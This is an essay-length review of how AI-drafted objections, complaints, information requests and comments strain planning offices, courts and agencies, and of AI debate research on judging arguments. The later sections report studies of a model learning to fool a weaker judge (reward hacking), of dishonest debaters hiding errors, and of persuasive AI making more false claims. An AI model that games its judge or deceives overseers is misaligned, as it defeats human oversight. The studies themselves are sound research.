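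Duck reports that developers also use AI to draft planning statements, heritage assessments and other supporting documents. One consultant told the London Assembly that his firm had built "virtual planning committees" for every local authority, which model what individual councillors care about to show developers how a scheme is likely to fare. Lauren Andres, a professor of planning at University College London, warned that AI could favour people with better access to technology and more skill in using it. Developers may therefore gain a larger advantage over residents in other parts of the planning process, even if AI narrows the gap in letter-writing.

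An objection letter can also include points that came from the chatbot rather than the resident. Longwall describes an objector to a scheme of 160 homes who accidentally sent the council their conversation with ChatGPT. The resident got a first draft based on their own concerns, then asked what else to add. The chatbot suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the combined effect of nearby developments, none of which the resident had mentioned. Longwall finds this worrying, but a paid consultant might have offered a similar list, and a resident could be glad to learn that flood risk counts in planning while house prices don't. The consultant, though, should check whether the site floods before including flood risk in the letter. If the resident doesn't check, the officer has to, and she can't tell from the letter which points the resident cares about.

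#### A claim that someone can check

Shahid named Greater Cambridge as a place where the public was using AI to flood the planning service. The first proposals for the area's local plan drew about 10,000 individual comments in November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, according to Cambridge City Council (2025). The consultation on the draft plan, which ran from December 2025 into January 2026, drew over 8,400 comments from more than 1,280 people and organisations, according to Cambridge City Council's *Updated Greater Cambridge Local Plan published ahead of final public consultation* (2026).

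There were fewer comments after AI arrived than before. This doesn't quite refute Shahid, because the two consultations covered different stages of the plan and she may have had individual planning applications in mind. The comments could also have become much longer, which would fit with Schmitz and colleagues often finding that the problem was complexity rather than numbers. The council has published the comments from both rounds, so a researcher could compare their lengths.

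Longer comments would matter more now because the government expects councils to finish a local plan within 30 months. Quartermain notes that councils must also hold three rounds of consultation, the first before the 30 months begin. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes PlanAI, a tool that several authorities have been trying out to analyse the responses.

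### Requests for government information

Freedom-of-information laws let people ask a public body for documents it holds. Most of the work is in replying. A two-line request may oblige staff to search years of emails and black out other people's personal details, so AI can add to the burden even when the requests it writes are short.

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees these laws, says that staff who handle requests have noticed people using AI to write them. It says only that this "may explain" the rise in requests that many authorities saw in 2025. The local increases that Peters reports are small. Telford & Wrekin Council received 1,338 requests in a year, up 6% (about 76 requests, or three every two weeks), and the London borough of Merton reported a rise of 7%. Telford's response rate dipped as volumes rose, as one would expect from a team with no spare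 time. But AI need not be the cause of increases this small, since a single local controversy could generate 76 requests.

The Australian government made a stronger claim. It considered bringing back fees for federal information requests and, according to Schmitz and colleagues, cited a wave of AI-generated ones. They list this as a purely quantitative case, one of only eight in their dataset. Such cases are the hardest to attribute to AI, because a short request for documents offers few clues about who or what wrote it. The government is also less impartial here than a court would be, since information requests can embarrass ministers and fees would discourage all requests, including those written by people. The Guardian reported at the time that opposition politicians called the changes undemocratic. The government may still have been right about the cause, but to make a convincing case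 it would need to show how many of the new requests came from automated senders and how many staff hours those requests took.

### Japan's energy plan

Schmitz and colleagues also found that submissions to public consultations on Japan's Strategic Energy Plan were growing in number and complexity. The authorities dismissed some responses in batches and blocked others by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

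Blocking an IP address helps only if many comments come from it, so the authorities were probably dealing with a few very active senders as well as a public that suddenly found it easy to write. Those senders may have used AI, although the student who sent millions of comments to the FCC in 2017 did so without it. People in one office or university often share an address, so a block can silence someone who has written only once, and a determined sender can switch to another connection. Dismissing comments in batches is safe only if every comment in the batch makes the same point. Schmitz and colleagues think these measures appeared to work, but they did not try to measure how well.

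### Complaints about banks

Regulatory complaints are the second-largest group in the dataset, with ten cases. Consumer complaints in the United States are especially useful to researchers because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes them, showing both what a customer wrote and what the company did about it. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank or lender, which decides how to respond and whether to offer money.

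*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 consumer complaints submitted between January 2022 and August 2024 for signs of AI assistance. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) summarises work by Sang and Bae, who found that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints and that the language of these complaints is measurably different.

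It is harder to tell whether better wording wins more money. Even if AI-assisted complaints succeeded more often, the reason might be that people who take the trouble to consult a chatbot have also lost more or kept better records. A fair test has to change the wording while keeping the facts the same.

Priest (2026) ran such a test in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, but with AI systems making the decisions instead of companies. He took 1,000 complaints from the CFPB's database and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles, which varied the writer's apparent age, education, social status and location. He told the models to preserve every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy, or a payment.

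Style made little difference on average. Complaints whose writers sounded older, college-educated or higher in status did slightly better, but no group's rate of winning money was more than half a percentage point higher. Changes to the facts, such as adding a documented bank error, had 49 to 387 times as much effect.

For an individual, wording mattered more than those averages suggest. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about whether to pay the customer between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. In the one system where Priest broke down the variation, very little of it followed the writer's apparent background. Most came from the phrasing of a particular rewrite, which model had written it, and the order in which the system saw its options. Having a chatbot reword a complaint would therefore affect the decision more by chance than by improving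 the customer's overall odds.

Two other AI models checked a sample of the rewrites for changes of fact that could affect the remedy. One flagged 3.3% of the sample and the other 11.7%. But decisions also varied among the rewrites that neither model had flagged, so factual changes don't explain the whole effect.

Bank staff may react differently from these systems. A polished letter might worry a complaints manager who suspects a lawyer is involved, or bore one who has already read forty like it that day. Priest's test also excludes one of the main ways a chatbot could help, which is by asking a customer for facts she would otherwise have left out, such as when the payment left her account and what the bank told her on the phone.

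## Do overloaded institutions decide more slowly, or decide worse?

Argument abundance has mostly not led to long delays. US federal courts closed self-represented cases about as fast as before, and the IRS kept to its timetable despite receiving 44,821 comments. These bodies either had enough spare time to absorb the extra work or gave each submission less attention, and start and finish dates don't show which.

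Suppose an agency gives its staff 1,000 hours over ten weeks to read the comments on a rule. If 10,000 comments arrive, each gets six minutes. If 40,000 arrive, each gets a minute and a half, and the agency can still publish the rule on schedule. A stable timetable is therefore what we would expect if staff handled all the extra comments by reading faster.

Overload can harm decisions in three other ways. An institution may take longer to decide. It may spend its time writing excessive explanations, meant to survive a lawsuit rather than to inform anyone. Or it may make its procedures less open, for instance by deciding without inviting comments or by making it harder to file.

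| Harm | What would show it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Longer times to decision, a growing backlog | Recent cases that haven't finished yet |
| Hurried reading | Less time per submission, more missed points, different results in similar cases when the caseload rises | Normal timetables |
| Defensive over-documentation | Longer decisions that take more staff time | Long explanations that readers find useful |
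| Retreat from open procedure | More decisions without comments or hearings, higher fees, shorter deadlines | Urgent or trivial matters that never needed comments |

### The ossification debate

Long before AI, American administrative lawyers were arguing about delay, documentation and agencies' retreat from rulemaking. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, complained that notice-and-comment rulemaking had become so burdened by extra procedures, required analyses and outside review that agencies were looking for less participatory ways to make policy. Scholars call this growing rigidity "ossification".

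Comments are only one of the causes, but they matter. *Justice Denied*, McGarity's Senate testimony (2013), described how well-funded participants hire lawyers and consultants to launch "blunderbuss" attacks on every detail of a rule's legal and technical basis. The agency does not dare leave any of them unanswered. McGarity's main example was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which set limits on asbestos, benzene and cotton dust in its early years and then produced far fewer health standards in the 1980s and 1990s.

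Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explained why participants send agencies so much material. Someone who writes too much usually loses the reader, but an agency has to consider everything it receives. A participant therefore risks little by sending it all, and a rich one can win by wearing the others down. Groups with less money stop keeping up, and the agency then hears mainly from whoever is left. Wagner calls this information capture and thinks it can happen even when nobody intends it. If she is right, a flood of submissions could shift a rule towards the best-funded side without delaying it. AI might reduce this bias by helping small groups get through a long record, though it also makes the record longer.

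#### Forty years of rules at one department

If rulemaking had ossified, agencies should have proposed fewer rules, abandoned more of them, taken longer over the rest, and made more policy without public comment. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee 2012) checked all four predictions at the Department of the Interior. Yackee and Yackee matched 2,792 notice-and-comment proposals from 1950 to 1990 to any final rules that followed, then compared the years up to 1975 with later years, when ossification had supposedly set in. They chose this department because its main agencies existed throughout the period and covered subjects as different as grazing, national parks and endangered species.

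The department proposed and finished over 50% more rules a year in the later period, not counting the early 1950s, when it seldom invited comments. A 1973 law on endangered species accounts for much of the growth, so the increase doesn't show that rules had become easier to make. Two of the four main agencies produced fewer rules than before. The other results were mixed.

| Interior Department rules | Up to 1975 | 1976–1990 |
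|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final | 89% | 88% |
| Of those, final within 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Of those, final within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average proposal, National Park Service | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average final rule, National Park Service | 849 words | 4,014 words |

Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for ossification was fairly weak, because most rules still took less than a year and only 17 took five years or more. But their figures do show delay, and final park rules became nearly five times as long. Yackee and Yackee dispute only whether these changes did harm. In one 1959 park rule, the agency stated only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without saying what those were or whether there had been any. A 1986 rule on signs and structures in a park opposite the White House included nearly 6,000 words summarising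 and answering comments. A commenter would surely prefer the second, so it would be wrong to count all the extra length as waste.

Scholars then argued over how long is too long for a rulemaking. Yackee and Yackee took their standard from McGarity, who had described one to two years as normal in the early 1960s and found five years troubling. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, proposed using statutory deadlines, which agencies rarely meet. But an agency may miss a deadline only because Congress set one that was impossible to meet.

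McGarity conceded that the process works reasonably well for routine rules, such as the hundreds of pesticide limits and state plan approvals that EPA handles each year. He maintained that it fails for high-stakes rules, which companies will spend heavily to fight. This is a serious objection to studies of averages, because routine rules dominate them. Yackee and Yackee's own data offer him some support. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished slightly less than 60% of its endangered-species rules within a year, compared with nearly all its other rules. Endangered-species rules are often contested, but they also need more science, so opposition may not explain the delay.

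Other researchers have mostly agreed with the sceptics. Yackee and Yackee's earlier *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints may speed rules up, though the effect may fade or reverse for proposals that have been pending a long time. A review in Jotwell, an online journal, describes a study of 150 EPA rules in which White House review had almost no relationship to how long a rule took. None of these studies isolates the effect of comments. They tested the procedures that had built up since the 1970s together, so they don't show what would happen if the procedures stayed the same and the number of good arguments multiplied.

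#### Have agencies retreated?

Yackee and Yackee found no general rise in rules that the Interior Department issued without public comment, and two of its agencies issued far fewer such rules. They also cite Connor Raso's count for five other agencies, which issued only eight significant guidance documents for every 100 binding rules between 1996 and 2006. Agencies don't seem to have replaced rules with informal guidance on a large scale, though a single guidance document can matter more than a dozen minor rules.

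Agencies often issue rules without taking public comments first. *Open Minds and Harmless Errors* (Hickman and Thomson, 2016) cites a 2012 GAO finding that they did so for 35% of major rules and 44% of the others. For most of these major rules, agencies took comments afterwards and then usually issued a new final rule with replies. McGarity worries about the rest, because a supposedly interim rule can stay in force for years if nobody challenges it. The figures cover a single period and include rules that were urgent or trivial. To link a retreat from public comment to AI, someone would have to show that agencies with flooded dockets began skipping comments more often than other agencies did.

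The Board of Immigration Appeals, a Justice Department body that reviews deportation orders, now has both delays and restricted access. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the board completed over 20% fewer cases in the year to September 2025 while the number of appeals filed doubled. SCOTUSblog reports that the backlog grew by 58% in the 15 months to December 2025, to almost a quarter of a million cases. A change in the law also raised the fee for an appeal from $110 to $1,010. Neither source attributes these changes to AI. The government had reduced the number of board members and changed its immigration policy, so a growing backlog and a higher fee don't by themselves show that people are writing too much.

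### When the extra cases landed on someone else

In 2002, after the Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of 56,000 cases quickly, the same board began letting a single member uphold most deportation orders without giving reasons. It doubled its output almost at once. More of the people who lost then took their cases to the federal appeals courts, so the board had cleared its backlog partly by shifting work to those courts.

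Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, used this accident to study hurried reading. Judges had long suspected that heavy caseloads made appeals courts more willing to let a lower court's decision stand. Reversal rates had fallen for decades as caseloads rose, but that could have been because the extra appeals were weaker. Huang needed a court that suddenly became busier for a reason unrelated to the cases he was measuring.

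About three-quarters of the cases in the surge had started before immigration judges in the territory of two regional appeals courts, the Second Circuit (which includes New York) and the Ninth (which includes California). Each court's caseload rose by more than 40%, while caseloads in the other regional courts changed much less. Huang excluded the immigration cases and measured how often each court reversed trial judges, at least in part, in ordinary civil appeals, such as contract and copyright cases. Immigration appeals skip the trial courts, so the surge couldn't have changed the civil cases by crowding those courts.

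Three years into the surge in immigration cases, the reversal rate in civil appeals had fallen by about four percentage points in both the Second Circuit, from roughly 10%, and the Ninth, from roughly 13%. It stayed flat elsewhere. Out of 1,000 civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit, about 90 would succeed instead of 130, so 40 people would lose because of a backlog in unrelated immigration cases.

The drop was still there when Huang looked only at cases in which both sides had lawyers. The Second Circuit's reversals had also dropped in the late 1990s, when five of its 13 seats fell vacant, and they recovered once the Senate filled four of the seats. Politics can't easily explain that pattern, because the court became more Democratic both when the judges left and when the new ones arrived.

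The study gives strong evidence that workload changed who won, but it doesn't show that the busy courts made more mistakes. A judge with little time may be wise to trust a trial judge who heard the whole case, and Huang suggests that making an overloaded court review decisions more closely could add errors instead of removing them. He also warns against applying the four-point figure to other surges in cases. The federal trial courts have recently had a smaller increase in cases. Shah and Levy's figures imply that the extra self-represented lawsuits added roughly 8% to the civil caseload they counted, though each case also produced more paperwork.

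Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the change at the time. The courts kept citing the same legal standards, and Huang found no sudden shift in the number of civil appeals filed, even though the chance of winning one had dropped by about a third. If litigants with lawyers and money at stake didn't react to that drop, people who comment on a regulation are unlikely to notice when an agency starts skimming their comments.

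Research on patent examiners comes closer to measuring the quality of decisions. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed US examiners through promotions that cut the time they had for each application. The examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Examiners and appeals judges both seem to have defaulted to the decision that took less work, since rejecting an application or reversing a judge requires a written justification. For a busy planning officer or benefits official, refusing may be quicker than approving, in which case overload would hurt applicants.

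### Do agencies give way to numbers?

A flood of letters might also distort decisions if officials gave in to the side that sent more. EPA has been the best place to look for this because it publishes long responses to comments on its rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) summarises a study of 21 EPA proposals from 2012 to 2016. The researchers compared 720 mass comment campaigns with 417 comments from companies and other organisations. They recorded what each asked for on five points, such as who would have to comply and by when, and checked the requests against what EPA changed.

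| | Mass campaigns | Comments from organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged in EPA's response | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references to each | 3 | 14 |
| Consistency between requests and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

EPA noticed the campaigns but engaged with them much less. This is roughly what the law requires, since campaign letters averaged only 223 words, which left little room for new evidence. The last row is a weak measure of influence because EPA may have planned some of the changes anyway, and the two groups wanted different things. Regulated organisations often asked for later deadlines or lighter duties, while many campaigns demanded stricter rules, which may be harder to grant at the final stage.

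Other studies point the same way. *Policy Influence* coded whether each lobbying coalition got what it wanted in a random sample of rules, and found little evidence that pressure campaigns help. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, and much less often when they wanted a different policy. Officials who work under these rules seem hard to sway by numbers alone, perhaps unlike the board that voted on gas appliances in Southern California.

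*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) concluded that such comments were not a crisis "at this time" and reported no known widespread harm to the substance of rules. Its interviews with officials took place in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when campaign letters were usually short and alike. EPA referred more often to the longer campaign letters, so it might pay more attention to a campaign of 1,500-word AI-written letters that cite statutes and cost estimates. The old studies covered hardly any letters like these, so they can't settle whether officials would discount them.

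### Shoppers and officials

The idea that too much material can stop someone from deciding at all comes partly from research on shopping, where psychologists call the effect choice overload. In an experiment from 2000, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 24 jams or six. About 30% of the people who stopped at the small display later bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one.

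Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of having more options was almost exactly zero, but the results varied widely, and more options put people off in some experiments and helped them in others. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) examined 99 results from about 7,200 participants to explain the differences. Extra options did harm when they were hard to compare, when the task was difficult (for instance because of time pressure), when people didn't know what they wanted, and when people had to choose rather than browse. So choice overload seems to be real, but only under some conditions.

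The findings about shoppers apply only loosely to officials. A planning officer with 1,588 objections has too many arguments to weigh, but still only about three options: approve, refuse or approve with conditions. Planning officers and judges also can't walk away as shoppers can. People who must produce an answer are more likely to simplify the problem than to freeze, for example by reading only the summaries or relying on a colleague's view, so overload would show up as hurried reading.

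A US agency writing a rule that no statute requires is most like the shopper, because it can usually put the proposal aside, and outsiders may never learn why. Even so, the Interior Department abandoned about 12% of its proposals in the later period, compared with 11% in the earlier one. Like every count of published proposals, this comparison leaves out rules that officials never proposed because they dreaded the fight.

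Some features of Chernev and colleagues' harder tasks match an official's work, though. A council officer often has to weigh things that are hard to compare, such as forty new homes against the loss of a view, under time pressure. AI-written objections that raise every possible consideration with equal confidence could make that comparison harder, even though the number of options is the same.

### What AI has done so far

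Recent evidence only weakly supports the idea that overloaded institutions decide more slowly. Some offices have become slightly slower, and urgent cases in Germany are rising fast enough that longer waits there would not be surprising, but nobody has documented a large slowdown that AI clearly caused. The evidence that AI is making institutions document their decisions at greater length is about as weak. For instance, the IRS began writing longer explanations in response to lawsuits that started well before ChatGPT.

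Retreat has the most direct link to AI, although there are few examples. They include Japan's blocking of some senders during its energy consultation and Australia's proposal to charge for information requests. Officials in both countries were acting on their beliefs about AI, and such beliefs can lead them to restrict access even if they are wrong about who wrote the submissions.

Almost no one has measured hurried reading, though Huang's study and the work on patent examiners give good reason to expect it wherever staff are short of time. An agency could test for it cheaply by giving a few experienced readers a random sample of comments from a flooded docket, with as much time as they wanted, and counting the significant points it had not answered in its final rule. Repeating the exercise on a quiet docket would show how many points staff miss in normal conditions.

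The surge in self-represented cases at the federal court in Vermont is closer to Huang's experiment, since almost all of those cases concerned immigration delays. A researcher could compare how the court's judges handled unrelated civil cases before and during the surge, looking at the length of their opinions, how often they dismissed claims early and how often the appeals court reversed them. Vermont has few judges and few appeals, so only a large change would be detectable.

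## Can a decision-maker tell the better argument when every side argues well?

In experiments, people who hear two AI advocates argue opposite sides pick the right answer more often than they would without help. Hearing a single advocate helps less reliably and sometimes makes people less accurate. Most of these experiments used short exchanges about one question with a known answer, and few public decisions are that simple.

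### Does argument still carry information?

Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal wrote that he felt cynical about debate now that a chatbot can make a cogent-sounding case for almost any position. He concluded that debate is mostly a game "sealed inside language itself". Jerusalem Demsas answered him in *Who is arguing for?*, an essay in The Argument, the online magazine she edits. She argued that a chatbot can make any position sound good on its own, but in a debate the position also has to survive the best reply. In her view, the people arguing seldom change their minds, but the silent audience comparing the two sides does. Demsas, a former college debater, recalls opponents who proposed giving a third of US GDP to victims of the Iraq War. She thinks the debate would have been much better if they had asked a chatbot about their case. She expects audiences to choose on substance once all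 the writing is competent.

One reader replied that chatbots are very good at writing smooth prose that only seems coherent, so it takes more careful reading to say exactly what is wrong with an argument. The reader agreed that AI would help whoever was right if it found the strongest version of everyone's case. Models have become much better at rigorous reasoning since then, so they may now be closer to doing this, but reading the arguments carefully still takes time.

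Demsas's answer depends on an audience "capable of comparing the two". In a lawsuit, the opponent writes the reply, but in many consultations everyone sends their letters by the same deadline and nobody responds to anyone else's. The official then has to work out the best objection to each claim herself, which she is unlikely to do if she has a minute and a half per letter.

### When it makes sense to stop listening

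Someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones may do better to ignore both. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he republished in 2019. A friend had complained that people lack the basic skill of believing a valid argument, and Alexander decided that such a skill would be a terrible idea. He had once read books of fringe ancient history and found them obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, until the replies to them convinced him again. He eventually gave up and accepted what professional historians believed. He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness and limits it mostly to subjects he knows little about.

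The reasoning is sound as a matter of probability. Suppose half the flood-risk objections a council receives are well founded. Before AI, 80% of people with a well-founded objection wrote a cogent letter, and so did 20% of the others. A planning officer who read a cogent letter could then be 80% sure that the objection was well founded. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 90%, a cogent letter should make her only 51% sure, so she may as well ignore how cogent it is.

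A decision-maker shouldn't ignore the evidence in a polished argument, such as a dated photograph of water in the street. Judges seem able to distinguish evidence from polish at least some of the time, since US federal judges dismissed the more polished, AI-flagged complaints more often than the others.

Learned helplessness is also harder to defend in a public body than in a blogger. Alexander could fall back on the historians. An agency that stops letting arguments change its mind keeps its own draft, and a court that does so rules against whichever side has the burden of proof. The people who wrote the agency's draft would therefore gain a great deal if no one else's arguments could persuade it. A US agency would also still have to answer significant comments, even though they could no longer improve its decision.

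### Experiments with two AI advocates

Whether officials should give up on arguments depends on how well people can judge them. AI researchers have studied this because they want a person or a weaker model to be able to supervise an AI system that knows more. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which is wrong in half the cases.

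In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each judge saw two possible answers and three rounds of argument totalling at most 900 words, and software marked each quotation that came from the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. AI judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made a lone advocate more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises research that explains this drop in accuracy by showing that judges agree more often with a stronger advocate, even when the advocate is wrong.

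*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics and logic, with AI models as judges. On all nine, the judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single advocate. But debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and even then it was no better than giving the judge the text. The debaters probably helped more by finding the relevant passage than by arguing about it. That would still be valuable to an official who has no time to read a 900-page bundle, provided that someone checks the quotations.

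The newest experiment with human judges had no hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general subject. The table shows the share of right answers given without help or before seeing the arguments, and the share given after seeing them.

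| Study | Judges | Two advocates | One advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% → 76% | 48% → 54% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | not tested |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |

People's accuracy improved in the 2026 experiment, but more than four in ten were still wrong. Confidence was a useful guide, since 75% of participants who rated themselves at least 85% sure were right, though only about a quarter of judgments were that confident. Combining several people's votes and giving confident ones more weight raised accuracy to 65%. Discussing the debate in a small group did not improve accuracy.

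AI judges have done less consistently well, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, one model attempted a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second critiqued the solution, and a weaker third judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critics were no better than the judges at spotting errors, and the judges relied on the critics' objections instead of checking as much for themselves. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a busy human judge could easily rely on a critic in the same way.

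In the successful cases, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals didn't help. If the same is true in court, a judge might lose little by ending an exchange of motions after the first reply. But these problems had checkable solutions, and a second reply may matter more when the first contains new evidence.

### One flaw in two hundred steps

Debate can fail even when the honest side is competent and the judge is careful. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates between people about physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats it as the main way debate could fail as a method of supervising AI.

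Suppose a developer submits a traffic report whose conclusion depends on all 200 of its steps being right, and one step is wrong. A resident who has queued at the junction every morning for ten years is sure the conclusion is false, but neither she nor the developer can say which step is wrong. Each step takes ten minutes to check, so checking them all would take 33 hours. The inspector has time to check only 20 steps, which gives her a one in ten chance of catching the error. If she initially thought the report had a 50% chance of being sound, finding no error in those 20 steps should raise her confidence only to 53%.

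The inspector can't simply distrust long reports, because a sound one may also have 200 steps that all matter. Whether the report is sound or flawed, the developer says an error is unlikely, the resident says there must be one somewhere, and nearly every step the inspector checks is correct.

The mathematical version concerns a 617-digit number, RSA-2048. Mathematicians know it is a product of smaller primes, but not which ones. A dishonest debater could deny this by picking a value X and claiming that the number has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of those claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could use that ability to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, since the honest debater could explain to the judge why nobody can answer it. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

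A debater can introduce an error without deliberately planting it. Barnes and Christiano describe a method in which she asserts a series of supporting claims, each probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If her answer is wrong and she makes ten such claims, the chance that all of them are true is only about one in a thousand, so she has almost certainly said something false without knowing which claim it was. A chatbot asked to defend a weak position might do much the same by supplying one plausible supporting claim after another.

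The tactic worked less clearly in free-flowing debates, where dishonest debaters had easier options, such as speaking ambiguously or changing the subject. Officials probably encounter these evasions more often.

Researchers have since looked for rules that would remove the advantage. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the opponent estimate how likely each step is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. The first debater must then pick an estimate to dispute and defend his claim that it is wrong. If he doesn't know where his own error is, he can't reliably pick the right estimate to attack. The method is guaranteed to work only if small mistakes in the estimates wouldn't change the conclusion.

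*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents another protocol, in which the opponent only needs to know which steps the conclusion depends on most. It also proves a limit on debates of this kind, which is roughly that they take a lot of work when there are many separate places where an error would overturn the conclusion. The traffic report has 200 such places, so it is about the worst kind of argument for this kind of debate.

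Now suppose the developer's conclusion would hold unless at least 20 of the 200 steps were wrong. If it is false, an inspector who checks 20 steps at random has almost a 90% chance of finding an error. Barnes and Christiano would also trust an argument that is short enough to check completely or robust enough to withstand a few mistakes. An inspector can't run these protocols at a public inquiry, but she could ask the developer for several independent reasons to believe the traffic forecast instead of one long chain of reasoning.

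### More claims, more persuasion

Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same word limit. Outside the laboratory, one side can often write more, and the largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that this makes its case more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. The model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised that to 10.6. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated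 with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The extra claims were less accurate. The researchers used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims, and rated 81% of them accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. A typical conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive set-ups produced 22 claims, almost 30% of them inaccurate, so the listener heard six or seven false claims instead of about one. The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, because a model instructed to invent facts was no more convincing, and they were apparently a by-product of saying more.

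AI is also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. AI still moved listeners 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

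Listeners were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Among people contacted again five to ten months later, most of AI's persuasive effect had faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a planning committee that votes the same evening would decide before the effect had time to fade.

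These listeners were paid survey participants who heard only one side and didn't have to give reasons. They were also chatting with the model, and in the 2025 experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. An official who reads a letter and has to justify her decision is probably harder to sway. But she has the same difficulty as the listeners if she can't check most of what she reads.

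Volume can still sway a judge who hears from an opponent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The model learned to fool the judge, which approved more and more answers while fewer of them were right. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but sometimes left the critic without enough room to explain a real error.

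### How a hearing differs from an experiment

In most of these experiments, the researchers know the right answer. A planning committee weighing forty homes against the loss of a view has no right answer to check its decision against, and two sensible councillors can hear the same arguments and disagree. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) describes debates on subjective questions like this, where researchers can observe which side persuades the judge but can't measure how often the judge is right. Some parts of a planning dispute do have right answers, such as whether the site floods, and the experiments with known answers are a better guide to those.

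It is also hard to learn whom to trust without finding out who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had an AI assistant advise each of 420 students on four questions. On a fifth, the assistant argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure about. When students had learned the correct answer after each question, an assistant that had been right every time talked 67% of them out of their answer, and one that had been wrong every time persuaded 21%. Students who never learned the answers couldn't tell the two assistants apart. The one that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of them, compared with 38% for the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

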